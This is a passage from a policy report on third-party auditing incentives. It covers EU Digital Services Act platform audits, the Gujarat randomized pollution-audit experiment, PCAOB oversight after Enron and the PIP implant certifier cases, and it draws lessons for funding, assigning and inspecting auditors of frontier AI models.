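X's case was part of a pattern. In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on the main risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all four of which the Commission was investigating. At Facebook, EY skipped 14 provisions in total. In 2025, auditors still declined to conclude on Article 35(1), the duty to reduce risks, in 17 percent of the reports.

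EY's stated reason was that the Commission might hold significant evidence that EY had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 exempts a duty from the audit because a regulator is looking at it. EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully and imposed no limits.

Holznagel has the stronger argument. A regulator might always know something that an auditor does not, but the auditor can address this by stating the evidence for each conclusion. The practice also removes the audit where there is most reason to want one. The worry about liability is more understandable, and the Commission could reduce it by saying publicly what it expects of auditors in these cases. As of December 2025, it had not done so.

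Auditors can have good reason to decline to reach a conclusion when evidence is missing. The auditor of the clothing retailer Zalando cited insufficient evidence as its reason for leaving out many conclusions, and the rule on explanations seems meant for such cases.

### How to audit a vague duty

Suppose a video app tests its recommender system with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and the system shows 4 percent of them a video promoting self-harm within an hour. The company adds a filter, and the share falls to 3 percent. The Commission's rules require auditors to compare the risk before and after such a measure, so an auditor can repeat the test and confirm the fall. But the Act requires "effective" measures and sets no threshold, so someone still has to decide whether 3 percent is low enough.

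In practice, the platform has mostly set the standard. The Commission tells auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform provides. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor finds too lax, the regulation's preamble recommends a conclusion of "positive with comments". In the example, a company whose benchmark was "any reduction" could pass. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of the first 19 audits, quotes a critic who called such benchmarks an "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework".

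According to Zornetta, major audit firms objected during the Commission's 2023 consultation that leaving the criteria to auditors would make platforms harder to compare and could undermine the auditors' independence. The second worry makes sense, because an auditor who sets a strict standard has to defend it to the client paying the bill. Zornetta adds that even the more factual duties lack a common threshold for a "material" error. If a platform reports 1,000,000 removed posts and the true number is 1,030,000, one auditor might fail it and another might not mention the difference.

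Some auditors responded by refusing to interpret the law. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. In YouTube's first audit report, Google listed interpreting the law and developing benchmarks among its own responsibilities. Holznagel found that EY often copied the text of the Act as its criterion and added the platform's definition where there was one. Facebook, for example, defined a "timely" answer to a user's complaint as one within 72 hours. It counted a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocked the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. Publishing these definitions is useful because outsiders can now challenge them, but an auditor who accepts them without question is checking only whether Facebook follows its own interpretation of the law.

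Holznagel argues that the Act is itself the criterion and that auditors must therefore interpret it, even if they sometimes disagree, as courts do. The Commission's rules partly support this, since they require auditors to assess whether a platform identified its risks "appropriately" and whether its measures work, which no auditor can do by checking paperwork alone. Most auditors in the first round still kept to procedure. At Booking.com and Google Search, for example, they recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not say whether any feature already launched should have had one.

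The limits of this approach are clearest in the audits of recommender systems. In the YouTube audit, EY inspected documentation and code and confirmed that the main parameters matched what YouTube told the public. But it expressly gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording elsewhere. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's option to turn off profiling did not stay selected. EY did not raise this, though it could have been tested with a phone. The disappearance of negative conclusions on recommender systems is therefore weak evidence that the systems became safer.

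A few outside benchmarks now exist to help auditors. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which asking users to state their own age is not enough and high-risk content requires age verification. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with these guidelines. The Polish regulator, UKE, noted in *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* that the Union's board of national regulators has also published a first report on common systemic risks and ways to reduce them. Auditors therefore no longer have to invent the whole test, though they still lack a numerical threshold for "effective".

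### Auditors and the Commission on the same platforms

The Commission's fines under the Act had reached €870 million by December 2026 (Scott, 2026, *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*). The Commission fined X €120 million and AliExpress €550 million, which leaves about €200 million for Temu.

The AliExpress fine concerned illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. The company's first auditor had declined to conclude on its main risk duties. Temu had not published an audit when KPMG made its count. The European Commission applied the vague duty itself, without one, and preliminarily found Temu's measures against illegal products inadequate (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*). In both cases, a regulator judged a question that the first published round of audits had left open.

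X's fine in December 2025 was for breaching transparency duties, including by keeping an advertising archive that lacked essential data. BDO's audit report, published days earlier, contained no negative conclusion on any duty. BDO had withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation, so the report did not directly contradict the fine, but it gave readers little idea of what was wrong with the archive.

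Even a clear match or mismatch between an auditor's conclusions and the Commission's does not by itself show how good the audit was. FTI's negative conclusions on X fit the Commission's suspicions, but FTI knew about the investigation when it did the audit, so its conclusions were not fully independent. If an auditor passed X on a duty that the Commission later found X had broken, the auditor might have been careless, but it might also have covered a different year, seen less evidence or read the law differently. A court could also still overturn the Commission's decision. Only a conclusion that the auditor reached before the investigation opened, on the same duty and period, would be a good test, and such cases are rare so far.

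Auditors and the Commission also look at different problems. Auditors found the most faults in content moderation. The Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information by the time of KPMG's study, most often about systemic risks and relatively seldom about content moderation. This is partly a sensible division of labor. Auditors can check thousands of notices for delays, which the Commission has no time to do, and only three of the 15 investigations that followed from its requests had ended by then. The difference also suggests that auditors are strictest where the law is clearest.

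### Who bears the cost

Platforms must pay for the audits themselves, and Article 37 sets no scale or cap for the fees. The threshold of 45 million users exempts small companies. But it doesn't take revenue into account, so the charity that runs Wikipedia needs a yearly audit just as Google does. Zornetta also sees a problem with exempting platforms just below the threshold, because they can affect many people and nobody has to audit what they report.

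The audits are also growing. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that the third round adds the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which contains 44 commitments and 128 measures. Signing the code is voluntary, so a platform that wants a cheaper audit has a reason not to sign.

X cited legal uncertainty, not price, in objecting to its first audit. Companies and auditors can now raise both kinds of complaint with the Commission, which on December 4, 2026 opened a six-week consultation on how the Act is working. The Commission must finish its review by November 2027.

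## A randomized experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

X's change of auditors looks like shopping for a milder report, but a single case can't show how much the auditee-pays model distorts audits in general. Finding out requires repeating the auditors' measurements and comparing auditors the client chose with auditors it didn't choose. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) did both at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The auditors there measured smoke and wastewater, but they had the same reason to please the client as software auditors do.

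### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants, and sent its report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

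The safeguards were strict on paper. The board certified audit teams and re-examined them every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row (the Digital Services Act allows ten). An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate, and a factory that didn't file a report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Hardly anyone trusted the reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the area, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the required measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the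 audits abolished because the board did not follow up on them, but lost.

### What the researchers changed

Together with the board, Duflo and colleagues took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The reform had four parts:

- *Random assignment.* The researchers drew an auditor for each factory by lot, and the factory had to accept it.
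- *A fixed fee from a central pool.* The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever it reported.
- *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spot again for a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

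Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at factories in the ordinary system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms working that year had clients in both groups, so the researchers could also compare the same firm's reporting under two sets of incentives.

### Too many readings just under the limit

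The law allowed factories to emit 150 milligrams of suspended particles per cubic meter of air. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met this limit. They put 73 percent of factories in the narrow band between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

This bunching existed only in the auditors' reports. When the back-checkers took a second measurement, they found only 19 percent of factories in the band, and 59 percent over the limit. If the bunching had an innocent explanation, the real emissions would have been bunched too, and the back-checkers would have found them in the band. For example, owners might have saved money by installing just enough filters to get under the limit, or the government might have set the limit at a level that most factories could just about meet.

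An auditor who is inventing a number has good reason to pick one in that band, such as 140, because a reading of 170 gets the client into trouble and a reading of 20 might make an official curious. The back-checkers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. Apparently, some auditors were writing down a safe number without measuring, even where an honest reading would have made the client look better.

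Across all pollutants, the back-checkers found 56 percent of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors reported almost 85 percent. The difference, 29 percentage points, is the researchers' estimate of false reports of compliance.

### What the reform achieved

Under the reformed system the difference shrank to about 5 points, a fall of about 80 percent. Some cheating continued, as auditors still placed 39 percent of the particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent for the back-checkers. But audit firms with clients in both groups were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed rules. So the reform changed how the same firms behaved, rather than only attracting more honest ones.

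The reform also led factories to pollute less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per liter, from an average of 191. The legal limit was 30, so a factory could improve a lot and still be in violation. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which may be due to chance.

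Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases when readings were up to 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70 percent when they were above ten times the limit.

The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. Part of the estimated fall comes from a few extremely high readings in the ordinary group, and the estimate drops from 0.21 to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1 percent of readings. They argue that the high readings are genuine because those factories had long records of violations. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air was too small to distinguish from zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research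 network the four researchers belong to, reports a 28 percent cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result for air sound firmer than it was.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and had benefits of $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because they counted only the cost of buying pollution-control equipment, not of running it.

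The reform did not address missing audits, a problem that more honest auditors cannot fix. Around 30 percent of factories in each group filed no report, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them. Employers in New York do much the same.

### Which part did the work?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee without back-checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client. If clients still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains as valuable as before, even with back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

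The evidence on the separate effects of the reform's parts is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, as factories cleaned up, and then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began in January. The timing is consistent with the bonus having an effect, but the researchers did not randomize it, and something else could have changed that month. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain more honest reporting. By the researchers' estimate, honest measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than skipping it, while the fee was only 21,000 higher than under the old system. If nobody had been checking, the average auditor would have earned more by taking the new fee and continuing to make up numbers.

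A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of who picks the auditor. Italian mayors picked the accountants who audited their towns' budgets until a 2011 law replaced their choice with a random draw. Each town switched when its current auditor's term ran out, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) compared towns that had switched with towns still waiting. After the switch, towns increased their net budget surplus by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent, mainly by collecting more property tax. The effects were larger where auditors had been at greater risk of capture, for instance because they lived in the town they audited.

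National rules held the auditors' pay within a narrow range both before and after, so higher fees cannot explain the improvement. But besides changing who chose the auditors, the draw nearly ended reappointments, which fell from 57 percent of auditors to 1 percent, and brought in almost 14,000 new auditors. Vannutelli measured budgets and did not check whether the auditors' reports were true. The effects were larger where the auditors had more expertise, so a draw that ignores skill may lose some of the benefit of greater independence.

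### From experiment to routine

Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, a computer program now matches auditors with factories so that neither the auditors nor the board's officials have a say. Factories still pay for their own audits, but the price is fixed, so they can't use the money to reward or punish anyone. J-PAL says less about whether back-checks and accuracy bonuses also became routine.

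India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who audits the country's public bodies, later examined 26 of the scheme's reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues* (2022) found that the auditors' air readings did not match data from the board's own inspections and from the meters installed in some chimneys. Smoke varies from day to day, so a mismatch does not prove that anyone lied. But the board had not questioned auditors about obvious gaps, such as noise measurements taken only in the daytime when the limits differ at night. The reports were not public, so outsiders could not question them either. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts, although the number of factories it had to supervise had more than tripled in about a decade.

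India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since written random assignment of auditors into its national rules for environmental audits. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and another clause mentions audits that a project's owner assigns, so it is not yet clear how much of the auditee-pays model will remain.

Three of the four researchers and another colleague later tested an emissions market in Surat. Of 344 factories that were already installing continuous meters, they put half in the market, where emitting more costs more. J-PAL reports that these factories polluted 20 to 30 percent less than the rest. Both halves were getting the meters, so better measurement cannot explain the difference, which probably came from attaching a cost to the measured emissions.

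### Can a regulator back-check an AI audit?

Laboratories that measure emissions from the same chimney share a unit of measurement and a legal limit, but many claims about AI safety have no agreed unit and no limit. Brundage and colleagues write that the criteria for passing a test of a frontier model are often implicit, and that small differences in the setup, the model version or even the timing of queries can change the result substantially.

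Suppose an auditor reports that a model refused 98 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon, and a back-checker gets 91 percent. The auditor may have been dishonest, the back-checker may have worded the requests more cleverly, or the developer may have updated the model in the ten days between the tests. A regulator could remove some of this doubt by requiring the developer to keep a copy of the tested model and the auditor to keep the exact test. Repeating the test would then check the auditor's honesty, but not the quality of the test. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behavior testers find is only a lower bound on what a model can do. An honest auditor can miss a danger that the next one finds, and docking the first auditor's pay for it would be unfair.

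Looking for suspicious bunching would not work either, because it requires a numerical limit and a few hundred reports, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

A second auditor could check the results of other AI audits, much as back-checkers can remeasure a chimney's smoke. New York could have one recalculate the impact ratios for a random fifth of the published bias audits, using the employers' full records. That would catch an auditor who had used only the rows that made the employer look good. It would be easier than back-checking a chimney, because last year's job applications stay the same between checks. The European Commission could do the same with a sample of the notices that platforms must answer without delay. Even at a frontier developer, a back-checker could confirm that the company kept its logs, or that it ran the tests it had promised before a release, but could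 not verify the judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### A lottery with few tickets

Random assignment needs a pool of auditors who can all do the job. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and Italy has more than 150,000 accountants who may audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialized organizations assessing frontier AI had only a few hundred full-time employees in total, many of them in government institutes. Apollo Research, which had 15 to 20 of these employees, concentrates on deception by AI models, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. A random draw could easily assign Apollo to assess a developer's defenses against bioweapons.

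Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia to cover all the necessary skills, and a regulator could then pick a consortium at random. If there were only two or three, each developer would soon know them all, and random selection would add little. A regulator could also take the choice away from the company by appointing the auditor on grounds of skill, but this would give officials the discretion that Gujarat's software was meant to remove. An auditor would need a long time to learn a frontier developer's business, and Duflo and colleagues say assignments should last longer than a year in such cases.

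### Who else could pay

Changing how audits are funded is easier than making auditors more skilled. In an appendix on the auditee-pays model, Brundage and colleagues note that philanthropy and developers now fund most assessments of frontier AI, and they list several other possible sources of funding.

A pool run by a regulator is closest to what worked in Gujarat. An industry-wide levy could fund it, and Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for far more auditing than exists today. A levy of 0.1 percent on developers with a combined revenue of $50 billion would raise $50 million a year. Brundage and colleagues would also consider letting an industry body administer the levy. This seems riskier, because the audited companies would choose their auditors together instead of one by one.

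Insurers could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues like this option because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has a strong incentive to want the truth. But that incentive extends only to losses the insurer has agreed to cover. If a policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $100 million disaster as in a $100 billion one.

Business customers in high-stakes fields could also pay for audits. A hospital that relies on a model wants to know about the model's errors, but each hospital would prefer that another one paid for the audit, and none has much reason to pay for checks on dangers to people who are not its patients. Funding could also come from a mix of all these sources.

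Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend any of these options, because there is so little evidence on how well they work. That caution is reasonable for insurers and customers, which neither Duflo and colleagues nor Vannutelli tested. The case for a central pool is stronger, as long as somebody also checks the auditors' work.

Even if someone else paid the auditor, frontier developers could still apply pressure by withholding access, which Gujarat's factories could not do. Developers mostly let assessors in voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessor may soften its findings to keep its access to the next model. Even a charity that takes no money from the developer has this problem. An auditor in Gujarat could write an unwelcome report knowing that next year's assignment would be drawn at random and that the factory had to admit whoever was drawn.

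## Financial auditing after Enron: inspecting the auditors

The back-checks in Gujarat ran for two years as part of an experiment. In the United States, a permanent body has inspected the auditors of listed companies since 2003. Congress created it after one of the world's largest accounting firms approved Enron's books while the company was hiding its debts.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, used a web of partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. On October 16, 2001 it announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and told analysts that it would reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. By early December it was bankrupt. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms, had approved its accounts year after year.

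In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Refusing to approve the accounts would have put about $1 million a week in fees at risk. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They had doubts about its accounting, but one noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. This doesn't prove that Andersen compromised its judgment for money. The audit fee alone was also a strong temptation, so a ban on consulting would have removed only part of the problem.

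When Andersen's staff learned that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, was looking into Enron, they shredded documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. Andersen gave up its licenses and the other national firms bought most of its practices, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little of the firm remained.

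The big accounting firms already had a system for reviewing one another's work, and about a month after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review.

### What Congress changed

The U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 107–204* (2002), better known as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, left companies paying their own auditors but changed most of the other terms:

- An audit firm may not sell its audit clients bookkeeping, financial software design, valuations, internal auditing, legal services or several other kinds of work. It may still sell them tax advice if the client's audit committee agrees beforehand.
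- That committee, made up of directors who are independent of management, hires, pays and oversees the auditor. The executives who prepare the accounts no longer choose who checks them.
- The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years.
- The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts. If they willfully certify false ones, they face up to 20 years in prison.
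- Under Section 404, managers must assess each year whether the company's internal controls work, and the auditor must examine that assessment.

The rotation rule is weaker than it sounds, because only the partner has to change and the audit firm can stay. Deloitte, for example, has audited Procter & Gamble since 1890. A new partner who lost such a client would have to explain the loss to colleagues who have relied on its fees for decades.

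Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines them. An unregistered firm may not audit a listed company, so registration works much like a license. To register, a firm must list its clients and what each pays it for audits and other services, and must agree to hand over any documents the PCAOB requests. Exactly two of the five board members must be accountants, and none may take money from an audit firm, apart from fixed retirement payments. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation outside the government, funded by compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers.

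### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Its inspectors review selected parts of an audit, most often the revenue figures, and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence. For example, an auditor might have accepted the client's own sales spreadsheet without comparing it with delivery records. If the evidence was too weak to support the audit opinion, the inspectors record a Part I.A deficiency.

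Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO USA | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

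Smaller firms do worse than the Big Four. Across all firms, inspectors found problems in 39 percent of the audits they examined in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

These rates are probably higher than the failure rate for audits in general, because the PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects for their risk and only some at random. A failed audit also does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on KPMG. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. The center represents the audit industry, and its figure gives limited reassurance. Companies correct only the errors that somebody finds, and an auditor who skipped the checks is unlikely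 to find them.

The sudden improvement in 2025 has also met with suspicion. The combined rate for the Big Four fell from 20 to 8 percent, when the earlier trend pointed to somewhere between 14 and 17. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. EY credits its own result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But audit firms can ask the PCAOB to strike findings from a draft report, and one law firm advised that there had "never been a better time" to challenge them. In 2026 the PCAOB spread the dates of the four firms' reports over nine weeks and published no study explaining the improvement, whereas in 2025 it had dated all four reports the same day and published such a study.

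The CLS Blue Sky Blog analysis concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process. The odds rule out luck, but the cause could be better audits, more lenient inspectors, or the selection of easier audits to inspect. Inspecting a fixed random sample each year and publishing those results separately would at least show whether selection was the cause.

### Does inspection improve audits?

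The rate of deficiencies that inspectors find depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors, so it doesn't show whether inspections improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016) used a better comparison, between foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect and those it couldn't. Some governments, including China's, had refused to let it inspect auditors on their territory, even those who audited companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Before inspections began, the two groups had not differed in these ways. This is fairly good evidence that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors more careful, though the countries that refused inspections may have changed in other ways too.

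Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the inspection regime. This suggests that investors trusted reported earnings more, though such trust can be misplaced, as it was at Enron.

Inspection also changed who does audits. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley, and found that they tended to be worse than the firms that stayed. Losing weaker firms is a gain for a profession that has plenty of others.

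### Relief for small companies

Audit fees weighed more heavily on small companies, so Congress and regulators granted a series of exemptions, nearly all from the auditor's examination of internal controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement for the smallest companies until 2010, when Congress permanently exempted those whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with revenue below $100 million.

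The exemptions may make companies' accounts less reliable. In 2013 the GAO reported that exempt companies had to correct their accounts more often than others, though small companies have fewer accountants and might make more mistakes under any rules. An exempt company still needs a yearly audit from a registered firm, and its executives must still certify the accounts. Congress removed only the most expensive layer of checking, which seems a better model for AI than excusing small developers from audits altogether.

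### The inspector under pressure

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, as part of a budget bill that passed by 215 votes to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The SEC had set aside at most $100 million for the work, a quarter of what the PCAOB was spending. Supporters thought the two bodies duplicated each other's work. Critics doubted that the SEC could rebuild the inspection program within a year while renegotiating dozens of agreements on inspections abroad. The plan failed because the Senate's parliamentarian did not consider it a budget matter, so it needed 60 votes instead of a simple majority (Flook, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*, 2025).

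The SEC then shrank the PCAOB without a new law. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget and rules. Congress had let the SEC remove members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010. By early 2026 the SEC had removed four of the five members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. It also cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and the 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362 million, CFO Dive reported. The PCAOB expected to end the year with 817 staff, 47 fewer. The board has approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, about an eighth less than in 2025.

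Some of the new board's policies also reduce the scrutiny of audit firms. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a June 2026 proposal to drop a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports a plan to close the office that represents investors. According to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026), the board's five-year plan aims enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This saves effort, but it spares auditors who do careless work for clients that happen to be honest.

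Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) faulted 66 percent of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025. The board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants a permanent inspection program for those auditors by early 2027, according to the same article. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the board has also set up an enforcement unit for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

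### An auditor of auditors for AI

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar nonprofit for frontier AI. It could punish careless auditors, for example by withdrawing their accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They prefer a nonprofit to a government agency because a nonprofit could adapt as fast as the private sector. In the meantime, they suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of how good existing audits are, and publish the results.

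Unlike the PCAOB, such a body could inspect every audit, because it would have only a handful of frontier developers to cover. This would remove any doubt about how it chose which audits to inspect.

The obvious objection is that AI auditing is not ready for an inspector, whereas financial auditing was by 2002. US law had required audits of listed companies since the 1930s, so there were already detailed accounting rules, professional exams and many thousands of qualified auditors. The PCAOB began by adopting auditing standards that the profession had already written. An inspector has no such rulebook for AI if two auditors disagree about whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable.

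This is a good reason to limit what the inspector does at first, but not a reason to wait. A Part I.A deficiency is a finding about missing evidence, and an AI inspector could look for the same thing. It could check whether the auditor confirmed that the model it tested was the one the developer released, and whether the auditor read the logs or only the developer's summary of them. The inspector needs records to check this, but not an agreed threshold for safety. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) warns that without records made at the time, oversight "begins too late". The years before 2002 also give little reason to wait, since in some of them the accounting profession reviewed itself and gave itself clean reports.

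The shortage of people is harder to solve. The PCAOB employs more people than all the specialized assessors of frontier AI combined. An AI inspector with 50 experts would have to hire many of them from the firms it inspects, and some would later go back. Such moves can cause problems, as they did in accounting. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired.

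The heaviest penalty is difficult to use when only a few firms can do the work. The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80 percent of the US stock market's value. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of putting the firm on trial, and many observers thought they were afraid of losing another major firm after Andersen. The problem could be worse in frontier AI, because a single organization may be the only one able to test for a particular danger. If an inspector withdrew that organization's accreditation, developers would have nobody to do the test.

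An inspector therefore needs penalties that stop short of closing a firm. The PCAOB can fine firms and bar individual accountants from auditing listed companies. An inspector of AI auditors could do the same, and could also make a firm repeat a careless audit at its own expense with different people in charge.

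## Faulty breast implants and the liability of certifiers

Regulators can fine a careless auditor, and the people it failed to protect can sue it. The best-known such lawsuits began after March 2010, when French inspectors found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was filling breast implants with unapproved silicone. PIP went into liquidation the same month, so thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. While the courts were deciding what duties a certifier has to patients, the European Union tightened its rules for medical devices so much that certifiers could not keep up with the work.

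### What the certifier saw

Under a 1993 directive, PIP needed the approval of a notified body to sell its implants in the European Union. It could choose any body designated for such devices, and it signed a contract with TÜV. *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, by Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, divides a notified body's work into three tasks. The body audited the quality system, meaning the maker's written procedures for designing, producing and inspecting the implants. It examined a design dossier, and PIP's named the approved filling, a medical-grade gel from the supplier NuSil. It also had to return periodically to check that the maker was following those procedures.

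Criminal investigators later established that in October 2002 PIP had started using industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. The *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020) of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, describes how PIP switched production to the approved gel before each visit and hid all traces of the industrial silicone. The auditors therefore saw a factory that followed its procedures perfectly, and they never had an implant tested.

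PIP was less careful with its purchasing records. It deleted records of buying the unapproved gel but did not invent purchases of the approved one, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, however, write that PIP also falsified invoices to cover the gap. In 2004 PIP bought no approved gel but made about 20,000 implants. An auditor could have caught the fraud by comparing those two numbers, or by asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly compare the developer's bills for computing power with the training runs it has declared.

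More than 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, according to *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices*. The gel could cause inflammation, and the implants were prone to rupture. Because PIP had used the approved gel in some implants and industrial gel in others, a woman could find out which gel she had only by having the implant removed.

### Schmitt: no duty to look without a warning sign

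Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, received PIP implants in December 2008, had them removed in 2012 and claimed €40,000 from TÜV. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's top court what the directive had required of TÜV.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), gave an answer in three parts:

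- A notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read the maker's business records. The directive allowed all of these without requiring them.
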